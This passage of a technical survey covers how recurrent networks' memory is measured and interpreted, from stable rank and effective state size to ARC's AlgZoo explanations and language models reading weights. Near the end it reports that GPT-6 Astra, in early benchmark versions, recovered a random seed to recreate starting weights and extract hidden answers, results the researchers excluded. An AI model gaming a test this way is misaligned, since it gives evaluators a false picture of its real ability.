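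The stable rank of W can be computed from W alone, but it is a poor guide to how much of the hidden state a network uses. Before training, a random matrix for 400 units has a stable rank of about 100. If training adds a rank-one piece of strength 10, the stable rank drops to about 5, although all the other directions are still there. Since training often makes low-rank changes, a drop like this needn't mean that the network uses less of its hidden state.

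Networks that produce identical outputs can also have different stable ranks. The two ReLU matrices from the rescaling example have stable ranks of 1.47 and 1.02.

### Sensitivity to past inputs

Dobson and Ragni apply stable rank to a different matrix, which describes how the hidden state depends on all the inputs so far:

```
J_t = [∂h_t/∂x_1, ∂h_t/∂x_2, ..., ∂h_t/∂x_t]
```

Each block of J_t shows how a small change to one input would change the state at step t. In a linear network, J_t is the controllability matrix with its blocks in reverse order, so W and U are enough to compute it. In a nonlinear network, each step also multiplies the sensitivity by the slope of f at the current activity, so researchers have to run the network on actual inputs to compute J_t.

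Dobson and Ragni compared three kinds of network with 200 units over 100 steps. Before training, the stable rank of J_t in an ordinary network with random weights levelled off quickly, far below 200. In a network with an orthogonal matrix, it rose for longer but also levelled off well below 200. In a network with a fixed shift matrix, it grew at a constant rate for all 100 steps. The results were similar for independent random inputs and for inputs that changed gradually. But these untrained networks seem to have been linear. If so, J_t can't depend on the inputs, and the second set of inputs adds no evidence.

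The straight line follows from the design of the shift network, which has two units for each of the 100 steps and moves each input through the chain without mixing it with the others. J_t therefore contains t separate copies of the same input weights, and its stable rank is t times that of one copy. The growth would stop after 100 steps, when the chain is full.

The plateau in the orthogonal network is harder to interpret. Stable rank can be low even when little information has been lost, although Dobson and Ragni describe low stable rank as an information bottleneck. Suppose J_t has one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0.3. Its stable rank is only 9.9, but if the noise in the state is about 0.01, a readout could still recover all 100 directions. The rotations in a random orthogonal network lose no information, but something similar probably happens there because the input drives some rotation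 blocks more strongly than others.

Dobson and Ragni then trained all three types on the copy task with lags of 100 and 250 steps. These networks were much larger, with eight units for every step of the sequence, which gave 960 units at lag 100 and 2,160 at lag 250. The shift network solved the task at both lags. The orthogonal network came close to a perfect score at lag 100 but fell back to the level of guessing, and at lag 250 it never beat guessing. The ordinary network's training diverged at both lags. The results are averages over three runs.

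The copy task requires a network to hold only 30 bits, so networks with 960 units can't have failed for lack of capacity. The orthogonal solution that Henaff and colleagues built by hand needs about 257 units with 128 rotation blocks. The orthogonal networks must therefore have failed to learn a solution that they had enough units to implement.

The shift network also had a much easier learning problem. Its recurrent matrix was fixed, while an ordinary network of 960 units had to train 921,600 recurrent weights. In the copy task, the network must output each symbol a fixed number of steps after it arrives. In a shift network, the symbol is always in the same eight units at that step, so the readout can learn to read those units and ignore the rest. A fixed orthogonal matrix would have been a closer comparison.

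On the adding problem, too, only the shift network succeeded. But a single unit can hold the running total, so storing the answer doesn't require a high stable rank. Dobson and Ragni's explanation is that when the effects of different inputs point in similar directions, it is hard during training to trace an error to the input that caused it. That is a plausible reason why a high stable rank might help during training, but it doesn't show how much of its hidden state a trained network uses.

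Further tests by Dobson and Ragni show why W alone isn't enough for a nonlinear network. They kept the shift matrix and changed only f, so a heat map of W would look the same in every case. The stable rank was highest with no nonlinearity, somewhat lower with tanh, lower still with ReLU, and far lower with the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so the influence of an input falls at least fourfold at each further step. With one unit per step, the stable rank would stay near 1 + 1/16 + 1/256 + ..., or about 1.07, however long the chain.

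### Effective state size

A network can hold information that it never uses, so *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues, 2025) counts only the dimensions through which past inputs affect later outputs. The method starts with a matrix that gives the effect of every input on every output, and keeps the part that connects inputs before a given step to outputs from that step on. The rank of this part is the effective state size. For a linear network, it equals the size of the smallest hidden state that could produce the same outputs.

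Suppose the readout in the 100-unit identity network uses the one unit that receives input. Every earlier input then affects every later output equally, so all the entries in the relevant part of the matrix are the same and its rank is 1. The effective state size is 1 out of a possible 100.

For a linear network with fixed weights, W, U and V determine the effective state size. In Mamba and similar models, the recurrence depends on the input, so researchers have to run the model and may get a different value for each text. Each of these values is a lower bound on the state size that an equivalent network would need. The method doesn't cover tanh networks or LSTMs, because their updates are not linear in the hidden state.

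Rounding errors give almost every matrix full rank, so Parnichkun and colleagues either count the singular values above a threshold or use a formula based on entropy. For singular values of 0.9 and 0.5, the entropy formula gives 1.92, whereas the stable rank is 1.31. A claim that a network uses "twenty effective dimensions" therefore means little unless it specifies the formula.

Parnichkun and colleagues trained four types of model on associative recall with different numbers of pairs and state sizes. Effective state size per pair predicted accuracy much better than total state size per pair. Some models failed because their state was full, with an effective size close to the total, and only these models needed a larger state. Others failed with most of their state unused, because the effective size never grew during training.

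One of the four types, linear attention, has a recurrent matrix fixed at the identity. It used more of its state than two similar models with other diagonal matrices, and it avoided the failure in which state goes unused, even with 128 pairs. In the hand-built example, the identity held only a total, but linear attention writes each input into the state along a direction that depends on that input, so different inputs need not pile up in the same place. An identity matrix can therefore go with a nearly empty state or a well-used one, depending on how the inputs enter.

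Using more of the state isn't always better. Parnichkun and colleagues trained four language models with a billion parameters each and measured their effective state size at separator tokens, which mark the end of a passage. In the models that were best at recalling earlier word pairs, it dropped sharply at these tokens, presumably because the models discarded text they no longer needed. It didn't drop at all in the linear attention model, which was the worst at recall.

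### More features than dimensions

Ganguli and Sompolinsky's calculation showed that N units can hold more than N inputs if most inputs are zero, and trained networks can do this too. In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with two units to reproduce up to five input features after a fixed delay. The features differed in importance, and each was usually zero.

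| Delay | Features kept | Steps each feature is held | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

A feature needs a separate direction for each age, because the network has to track when the feature is due. The two-unit state therefore held four to six directions at every delay. As the delay grew, the network dropped whole features, starting with the least important. Holding all of them for a shorter time would not have helped, because a feature that disappears before it is due doesn't improve the output.

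The extra directions fit because a ReLU readout outputs zero for anything that points away from it. Inputs that are not yet due can therefore share the half of the plane that faces away from the readout, then move into line with it when they are due.

The network makes errors when several inputs are active at once. If an input that is due contributes 1 and a waiting input contributes −0.8, the output is 0.2 instead of 1. These errors are rare when inputs are rare. If each input is nonzero 1% of the time, a given pair coincides in only 0.01% of cases. In networks with a linear recurrence and a ReLU readout, Sharma and colleagues found that the angle spanned by the directions for successive ages changed sharply, from about 90 degrees with frequent inputs to about 270 degrees with rare ones.

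How much two hidden units can hold depends on how often the inputs are active, which an analysis of W alone cannot show. W is a 2 × 2 matrix with a rank of at most 2 whether the network keeps five features or one.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that only about 8% to 54% of the trained models showed the arrangements that Sharma and colleagues analysed. The counts show what a two-unit network can learn to hold, but a randomly chosen trained network may hold less.

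### 80 bits in 63 dimensions

Karuvally and colleagues report a tanh network that seems to store more bits than it has long-lived directions. The network had to repeat a sequence of 16 vectors, each with five entries of +1 or −1, for a total of 80 bits. Their linear circuit would need 80 eigenvalues with magnitude near 1, five at each of 16 angles. The trained network's eigenvalues clustered at the right 16 angles, but each cluster had only three or four, for a total of 63. They conclude that the network had learned a nonlinear code that compresses 80 bits into 63 dimensions.

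Bits and dimensions measure different things, so this is less surprising than it sounds. The linear circuit needs one dimension per entry because it works for any real numbers. These entries have only two possible values, so the halving unit can store four of them in one dimension.

The figure of 63 also comes from the eigenvalues of W, which describe a tanh network well only when its activity is small. At larger activity, tanh can push the state into directions outside the 63. The researchers would have needed to count dimensions in the recorded hidden states to find out how many the stored sequence occupied. The network is still a useful counterexample to estimating storage by counting eigenvalues near 1.

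The readout's precision also limits how much the state can hold. Shi and colleagues note that if each of N units lies between −R and R, and a readout can distinguish steps of size δ, the state has at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᴺ distinguishable values. For 64 tanh units and steps of 0.01, that is 201⁶⁴ values, or about 490 bits. A real network can't use all of these values, but the limit is well above one bit per unit.

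### Coding position by magnitude

Some trained networks use a code much like the halving unit's. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30. The longest sequences contain about 44 bits. Even the smallest networks, with 48 units, repeated 95% of test sequences perfectly.

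The researchers first tested whether each position in the sequence had its own set of directions in the hidden state. They searched for a rotation of the state and assigned the rotated directions to positions. Then they replaced the values along some positions' directions with values from another sequence and let the network continue. If the assignment was right, the network would output the other sequence's symbols at those positions and leave the rest unchanged. They also tried assigning directions to pairs of neighbouring symbols.

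Neither method worked in the small networks. But the researchers noticed that the update gates in these networks closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Symbols at different positions could then share the same directions and differ in size. To test this, the researchers changed a symbol by subtracting its vector and adding that of another symbol, both multiplied by a factor that depended only on the position. The table shows how often each method produced the intended sequence:

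| Units | Separate directions for each symbol | Separate directions for each pair | Separate magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

This is strong evidence that the small networks code position by magnitude, because the researchers changed the hidden state and got the output they predicted. The evidence is less clear for the largest networks, because both accounts predict their behaviour well, and Csordás and colleagues say that separate directions are compatible with a code based on magnitude.

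Counting dimensions can easily miss a code based on magnitude. In the halving unit, the sensitivities to the last four inputs are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. They lie along the same direction, so the rank of J_t is 1 even though all four inputs are recoverable. In the small GRUs, the scales come from gate values that the network computes at each step, so a heat map of the recurrent weights wouldn't show them.

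### Decoding past inputs from the state

The most direct way to measure what a hidden state contains is to train another network to read it. Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018) made an early attempt to picture memory this way in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*. They froze the weights of trained GRUs and LSTMs that predict text one character at a time. For each layer and each number of steps back, they trained a separate decoder to identify the character the network had read that many steps earlier. The memory signature is a heat map of the decoders' accuracy, with one row for each number of steps and one column for each character.

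This picture directly shows how far back the input can be recovered, which a heat map of W does not. In a GRU trained on Shakespeare, recovery accuracy fell steadily the further back a character was, at different rates for different characters. The network predicted the letter q poorly but remembered it comparatively well, and the reverse was true of y. Increasing the state from 80 to 640 units made past characters much easier to recover.

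A decoder can score well on a character the network didn't store, because English text is predictable. If it finds "ueen" in the state, for example, it can guess that a q came before. Koppula and colleagues also compared the GRU with a five-gram model, which uses only the preceding four characters. Any success that model has at recovering characters from further back must come from guessing, so the comparison is a partial control.

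A poor score is also ambiguous, because the decoder may be too weak. Koppula and colleagues found that recall declined in the deeper layers of four-layer language models. Doubling the depth of the decoders for the two deepest layers improved accuracy by less than 5%, so weak decoders were probably not the main cause of the decline. But Csordás and colleagues studied small GRUs that could repeat nearly every sequence. A search limited to separate directions would still have suggested that the state held almost nothing about individual positions.

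*Intrinsic timescale placement shapes temporal computation and learning in recurrent networks* (2026) uses a calculated measure and a decoded one. Each unit in its leaky networks has a built-in time constant, which determines how quickly an input's trace fades. The calculated measure, delay capacity, is how well a weighted sum of these traces can pick out the input from a given number of steps ago. If all the units have the same time constant, their traces are identical, so 64 units do no better than one.

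Delay capacity can be computed without recorded activity or W, but it ignores noise. The hand-built diagonal network with four different entries would get a perfect score over a window of four steps, even though it needs large readout weights. It therefore makes sense to also measure how much past input can be recovered from the trained network's state, as the paper does.

### Bits per parameter

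The estimate of 5 bits per parameter by Collins and colleagues concerns the weights, not the hidden state. If a network gets a share p of b random yes-or-no labels right, the stored information in bits is

```
b × (1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p))
```

A network that guesses has p = 0.5 and has stored nothing. A network with 10,000 parameters that gets 99% of 50,000 labels right has stored about 46,000 bits, or 4.6 per parameter. Collins and colleagues adjusted b and the training settings to maximize the total, using more than a thousand training runs per network size. The results ranged from 3 to 6 bits per parameter, and ordinary networks stored slightly more than gated ones.

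This is an estimate of what a type of network can store when researchers train it as well as they can. It doesn't show how much a particular trained matrix has stored, and neither would the rank of W or its heat map.

Collins and colleagues also found that on tasks such as language modelling, the limit on what the weights can store explained performance much better than the limit on what the hidden state can hold. A larger network may therefore score better on text because it has more weights, and we can't tell from the score alone whether it uses its larger hidden state to remember more.

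## Predicting behaviour from the weights alone

In most of the work above, researchers knew which task a network had learned before they looked at its weights, and many also recorded its hidden states. That makes it easy to find a plausible meaning for almost any pattern. A stricter test is to predict what the network does from its weights alone. Even Michaud and colleagues, who recovered short programs from networks, didn't meet this test, because their method also used the networks' hidden states.

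### What counts as an explanation

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, released *AlgZoo*, a set of very small trained networks, as test cases for complete explanations. The set contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 3, 1, 4, 2, the answer is the first position.

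These networks use ReLU and have no offsets, so they consist of just three matrices, U, W and V. After the last number, V gives each position a score, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. ARC describes its progress on three of them:

| Units | Sequence length | Weights in U, W and V | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 99.99% | yes |
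| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | only in part |

ARC requires an explanation to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights. Without looking at the weights, we might guess that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. A good explanation should give an estimate much closer to the true accuracy, and ARC judges explanations in two ways.

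One way to test an explanation of a network's weights is to compare it with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. With 10,000 random sequences, the measured accuracy of the 432-parameter network would typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true value. The explanation matches sampling if its error is no larger for the same amount of computation. Since an estimate for one network could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights to make many variants and averaging the squared error across them.

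The other is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much the explanation has to assume. A yes-or-no fact about the weights adds one bit, and a check that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11. Anything still surprising about the accuracy also adds to the total. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights. An explanation that goes through a huge number of cases one by one would fail this standard, even if it gave the right accuracy.

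### The ten-parameter network

It helps to start with a version that ARC built by hand, which is always right:

```
U = |  1 |      W = | −1   1 |      V = |  1  −1 |
    | −1 |          |  1  −1 |          | −1   1 |
```

With the inputs 3 and 5, it goes through these steps:

```
after 3:   (3, −3)                          ReLU gives (3, 0)
after 5:   (−3 + 5, 3 − 5) = (2, −2)        ReLU gives (2, 0)
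scores:    (2, −2)
```

The network outputs the first position, which is correct because 3 is the smaller number. For any pair, unit 1 ends with the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and unit 2 with the amount by which it falls short of the first. The entries on the matrix's strong diagonal subtract the first number from the second rather than preserving it.

To compare the trained network with this one, ARC rescaled the trained network's units so that its U had the same entries. This rescaling doesn't change a ReLU network's outputs. All the signs then matched. The diagonal entries of W were between −1 and 0, and the off-diagonal entries were at least 1.

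Here is a made-up matrix that fits this description:

```
W = | −0.8   1.3 |
    |  1.2  −0.7 |
```

Suppose the first number is 5 and the second is x. Unit 1 receives x − 4 and unit 2 receives 6 − x. If x is above 6, only unit 1 is active and the first position scores higher. If x is below 4, only unit 2 is active and the second position scores higher. Between 4 and 6 both units are active, and with the hand-built V the two positions' scores tie when x is exactly 5. This matrix is therefore as accurate as the hand-built one for positive first numbers, and also for negative ones.

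This kind of network has six cases, three for a positive first number and three for a negative one. In the four cases with one active unit, the ranges of the weights guarantee the right answer. In the two cases with both units active, the answer depends on how well the weights balance. ARC found that they balanced to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network fails only when the two numbers are almost equal.

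The size of the imbalance gives the error rate. If the inputs are independent normal random numbers, the pair is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The error rate is therefore the angle between the network's decision boundary and the line where the numbers are equal, summed over both halves of the line and divided by a full circle. This is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate that ARC measured. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

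ARC puts the total surprise at about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each entry of W is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for comparing the effects of the two inputs in the cases with one active unit;
- 22 bits for the two balances.

The 4 bits look unnecessary, since those comparisons follow from the sizes of the entries of W. The comparison with training is less exact, because ARC doesn't measure how many bits of optimisation training used. ARC argues that training probably had to get the balances this precise, and so plausibly used about 40 bits. The prediction of the error rate is better evidence, because it could easily have been wrong.

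### Where the explanations stop

The number of cases grows exponentially with sequence length, so ARC could not check them all for larger networks. For the 32-parameter network, it used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimates were about as efficient as sampling. ARC is less confident about this network, saying that it more or less understands it. The analysis also led to a hand-built network of the same type with 99.99% accuracy.

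In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for small groups of units that receive little from the rest. Units 2 and 4 form one such group. After rescaling, unit 2 receives the sum of both units' old values, and unit 4 receives the new input minus that sum. With the inputs 3, 1, 4 and 1, they go through these values:

| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
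| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The sum is the largest input so far. Unit 4 is active only when a new input exceeds the previous maximum, and its activation is then the difference between the two.

This pair is a good example of how a standard reading of W can fail. Its part of the recurrent matrix is approximately

```
|  1   1 |
| −1  −1 |
```

Both eigenvalues of this matrix are zero, and its square is zero too, so in a linear network the pair would lose every input within two steps. With ReLU, the pair can hold the largest input indefinitely, because ReLU stops unit 4 from going negative and cancelling the value in unit 2.

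ARC explained three more units in a similar way. Unit 7 holds the gap between the largest input so far and the latest one. Units 6 and 1 do nearly the same, but unit 6 ignores the second-latest input when finding the maximum, and unit 1 ignores the third-latest. Maxima that leave out one input are useful for the task because when the largest input is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten such maxima and reaches 99% accuracy, but it needs 22 units. The trained network has only 16, so it can't be using that design in full.

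The other 11 units are mostly more densely connected, and ARC could not match most of them to units in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five explained units are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complex units. ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of this network's accuracy from its weights. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger AlgoZoo networks. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described networks of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully and proposed matching sampling as an intermediate target.

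Researchers at ARC have met that target for a different kind of network, feedforward networks with random weights (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). Their method calculates the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the units' values from one layer to the next. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, it beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

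It is unclear how much of this applies to trained recurrent networks. The method's theory assumes that the weights are independent, but training coordinates them, and a recurrent network uses the same matrix at every step. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the number of layers divided by the width. That ratio is about 0.02 for their networks, but it would be about 0.6 for 16 recurrent units running for ten steps, counting each step as a layer.

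### Reading weights or probing with inputs

An easier test is to identify, from a known set of tasks, which one a network learned. Herrmann and colleagues built two collections of 1,000 LSTMs for this purpose and saved each network's weights at nine points in training. Each LSTM has two layers of 32 units, so it has eight recurrent matrices with 8,192 entries in total.

The networks in one collection learned to generate strings from artificial languages. Each string is a run of a's, then b's, c's and d's, and each language fixes how far the numbers of b's, c's and d's differ from the number of a's. For example, strings in one language always have one more b than a's, one fewer c and two more d's, as in abbddd and aabbbcdddd. There are 216 such languages. The networks in the other collection learned to recognise handwritten digits from 49 small tiles, and each network saw all its digits rotated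 by an angle specific to that network.

Herrmann and colleagues then trained six kinds of encoder, which are networks that summarise an LSTM in 16 numbers. Another network had to imitate the LSTM using this summary. The table shows the average imitation losses on LSTMs held out from training, where lower is better:

| Encoder | What it uses | Languages | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | mean, spread and quantiles of each weight matrix | 0.051 | 0.039 |
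| Flattened weights | all the weights in one long list | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Parameter transformer | the weights of each unit in turn | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| DWSNet | all the weights, ignoring how the units are numbered | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Fixed probing | outputs for a fixed set of learned inputs | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Interactive probing | outputs for inputs that depend on earlier outputs | 0.015 | 0.017 |

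The encoders have different weaknesses. Layer statistics can't distinguish a four-unit identity matrix from a cyclic shift, since both have four ones and twelve zeros. The flattened-weights encoder and the parameter transformer treat copies of a network with renumbered units as different networks. Herrmann and colleagues trained both encoders on such copies to reduce this problem, which DWSNet avoids by design. The probing encoders can't distinguish networks that give the same outputs.

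The researchers also trained a small network to predict facts about each LSTM from its summary, and compared this with training the encoder directly on the prediction. The best methods were:

| Collection | What to predict | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | which language the network learned | interactive probing, clearly |
| Languages | how often it produces valid strings | interactive probing, generally |
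| Digits | angle of rotation | both kinds of probing after imitation training; fixed probing with direct training |
| Digits | accuracy, gap between training and test results, and training step | DWSNet, most consistently |

Identifying the exact task was the hardest problem, and probing clearly did best on it. Interaction helps with the languages because an encoder can feed the network a letter that the network has just predicted, and follow a valid string to its end. With fixed inputs, the encoder would have to guess in advance how many of each letter a valid string contains. Herrmann and colleagues proved that fixed inputs can require exponentially more probes. For a similar set of languages with four letters and six possible values for each count, their argument gives 18 probes with interaction and 180 without.

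The weight encoders had access to everything that determines an LSTM's behaviour, and all but the layer statistics could in principle represent any reasonable function of the weights. They were still worse at identifying the task than encoders that had no access to the weights. Information in a weight matrix can therefore be very hard to extract, even with thousands of examples to learn from.

But the experiment doesn't show that reading weights is hopeless. The encoders had to learn from examples how an LSTM turns weights into behaviour. A person, however, already knows the update equation and can form a hypothesis, rewrite the matrix in other coordinates and calculate what the network should do. Anyone with the weights can also work out the response to any probing input, so in principle they can learn everything they could learn by probing.

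Probing can show that a network remembers how many a's it has read without showing whether it keeps the count in one unit, in a rotation or along a chain. A claim that a diagonal or a band of the weight matrix stores the count is about this mechanism. DWSNet's success at predicting training steps also suggests that weights contain traces of a network's history that are hard to see in its outputs.

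### Language models as readers

Large language models can read weights more like a person would, by writing programs to test hypotheses. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 210 tasks with small networks, some of them recurrent. The model could not train anything and could run a network at most 50 times.

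In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to work out exactly how many steps each of a recurrent network's four outputs would take to repeat. The network had about 20 units and contained six counters. Watching it run wouldn't have helped, because the answer could exceed 10¹³ steps and a single run showed only 1,024. The model read each counter and its period from the weights, then combined the periods with modular arithmetic. For example, an output that depends on counters with periods of 4, 7 and 9 may take 252 steps to repeat. GPT-6 Astra got all 20 networks right without running any of them.

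This is the clearest success in predicting a recurrent network's behaviour from its weights alone, and it covers far more steps than sampling could. But a program wrote these weights, so they had a clean design to find. Across the whole benchmark, the model passed all 478 tests on networks whose weights were written this way, and 241 of its 243 failures involved learned weights. Most of those 241 also depended on real data that the model couldn't see, such as photographs, so they don't show how well it would read a trained recurrent network.

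A correct answer also doesn't prove that the reader understood the network. In early versions of some tasks, GPT-6 Astra worked out the random number generator's seed from weights that training had left untouched, recreated the starting weights and used them to find the hidden answers. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded these results and rebuilt the tasks. Familiarity can also mislead a reader. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested another language model on image networks, which were not recurrent, and found that it took class names from the usual order of a well-known dataset even after Ahmed had changed the order.

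The LSTMs that Herrmann and colleagues trained would make a good next test. Researchers could give a language model the weights of one LSTM, without letting it run the LSTM, and ask it to identify which of the 216 languages the LSTM had learned.
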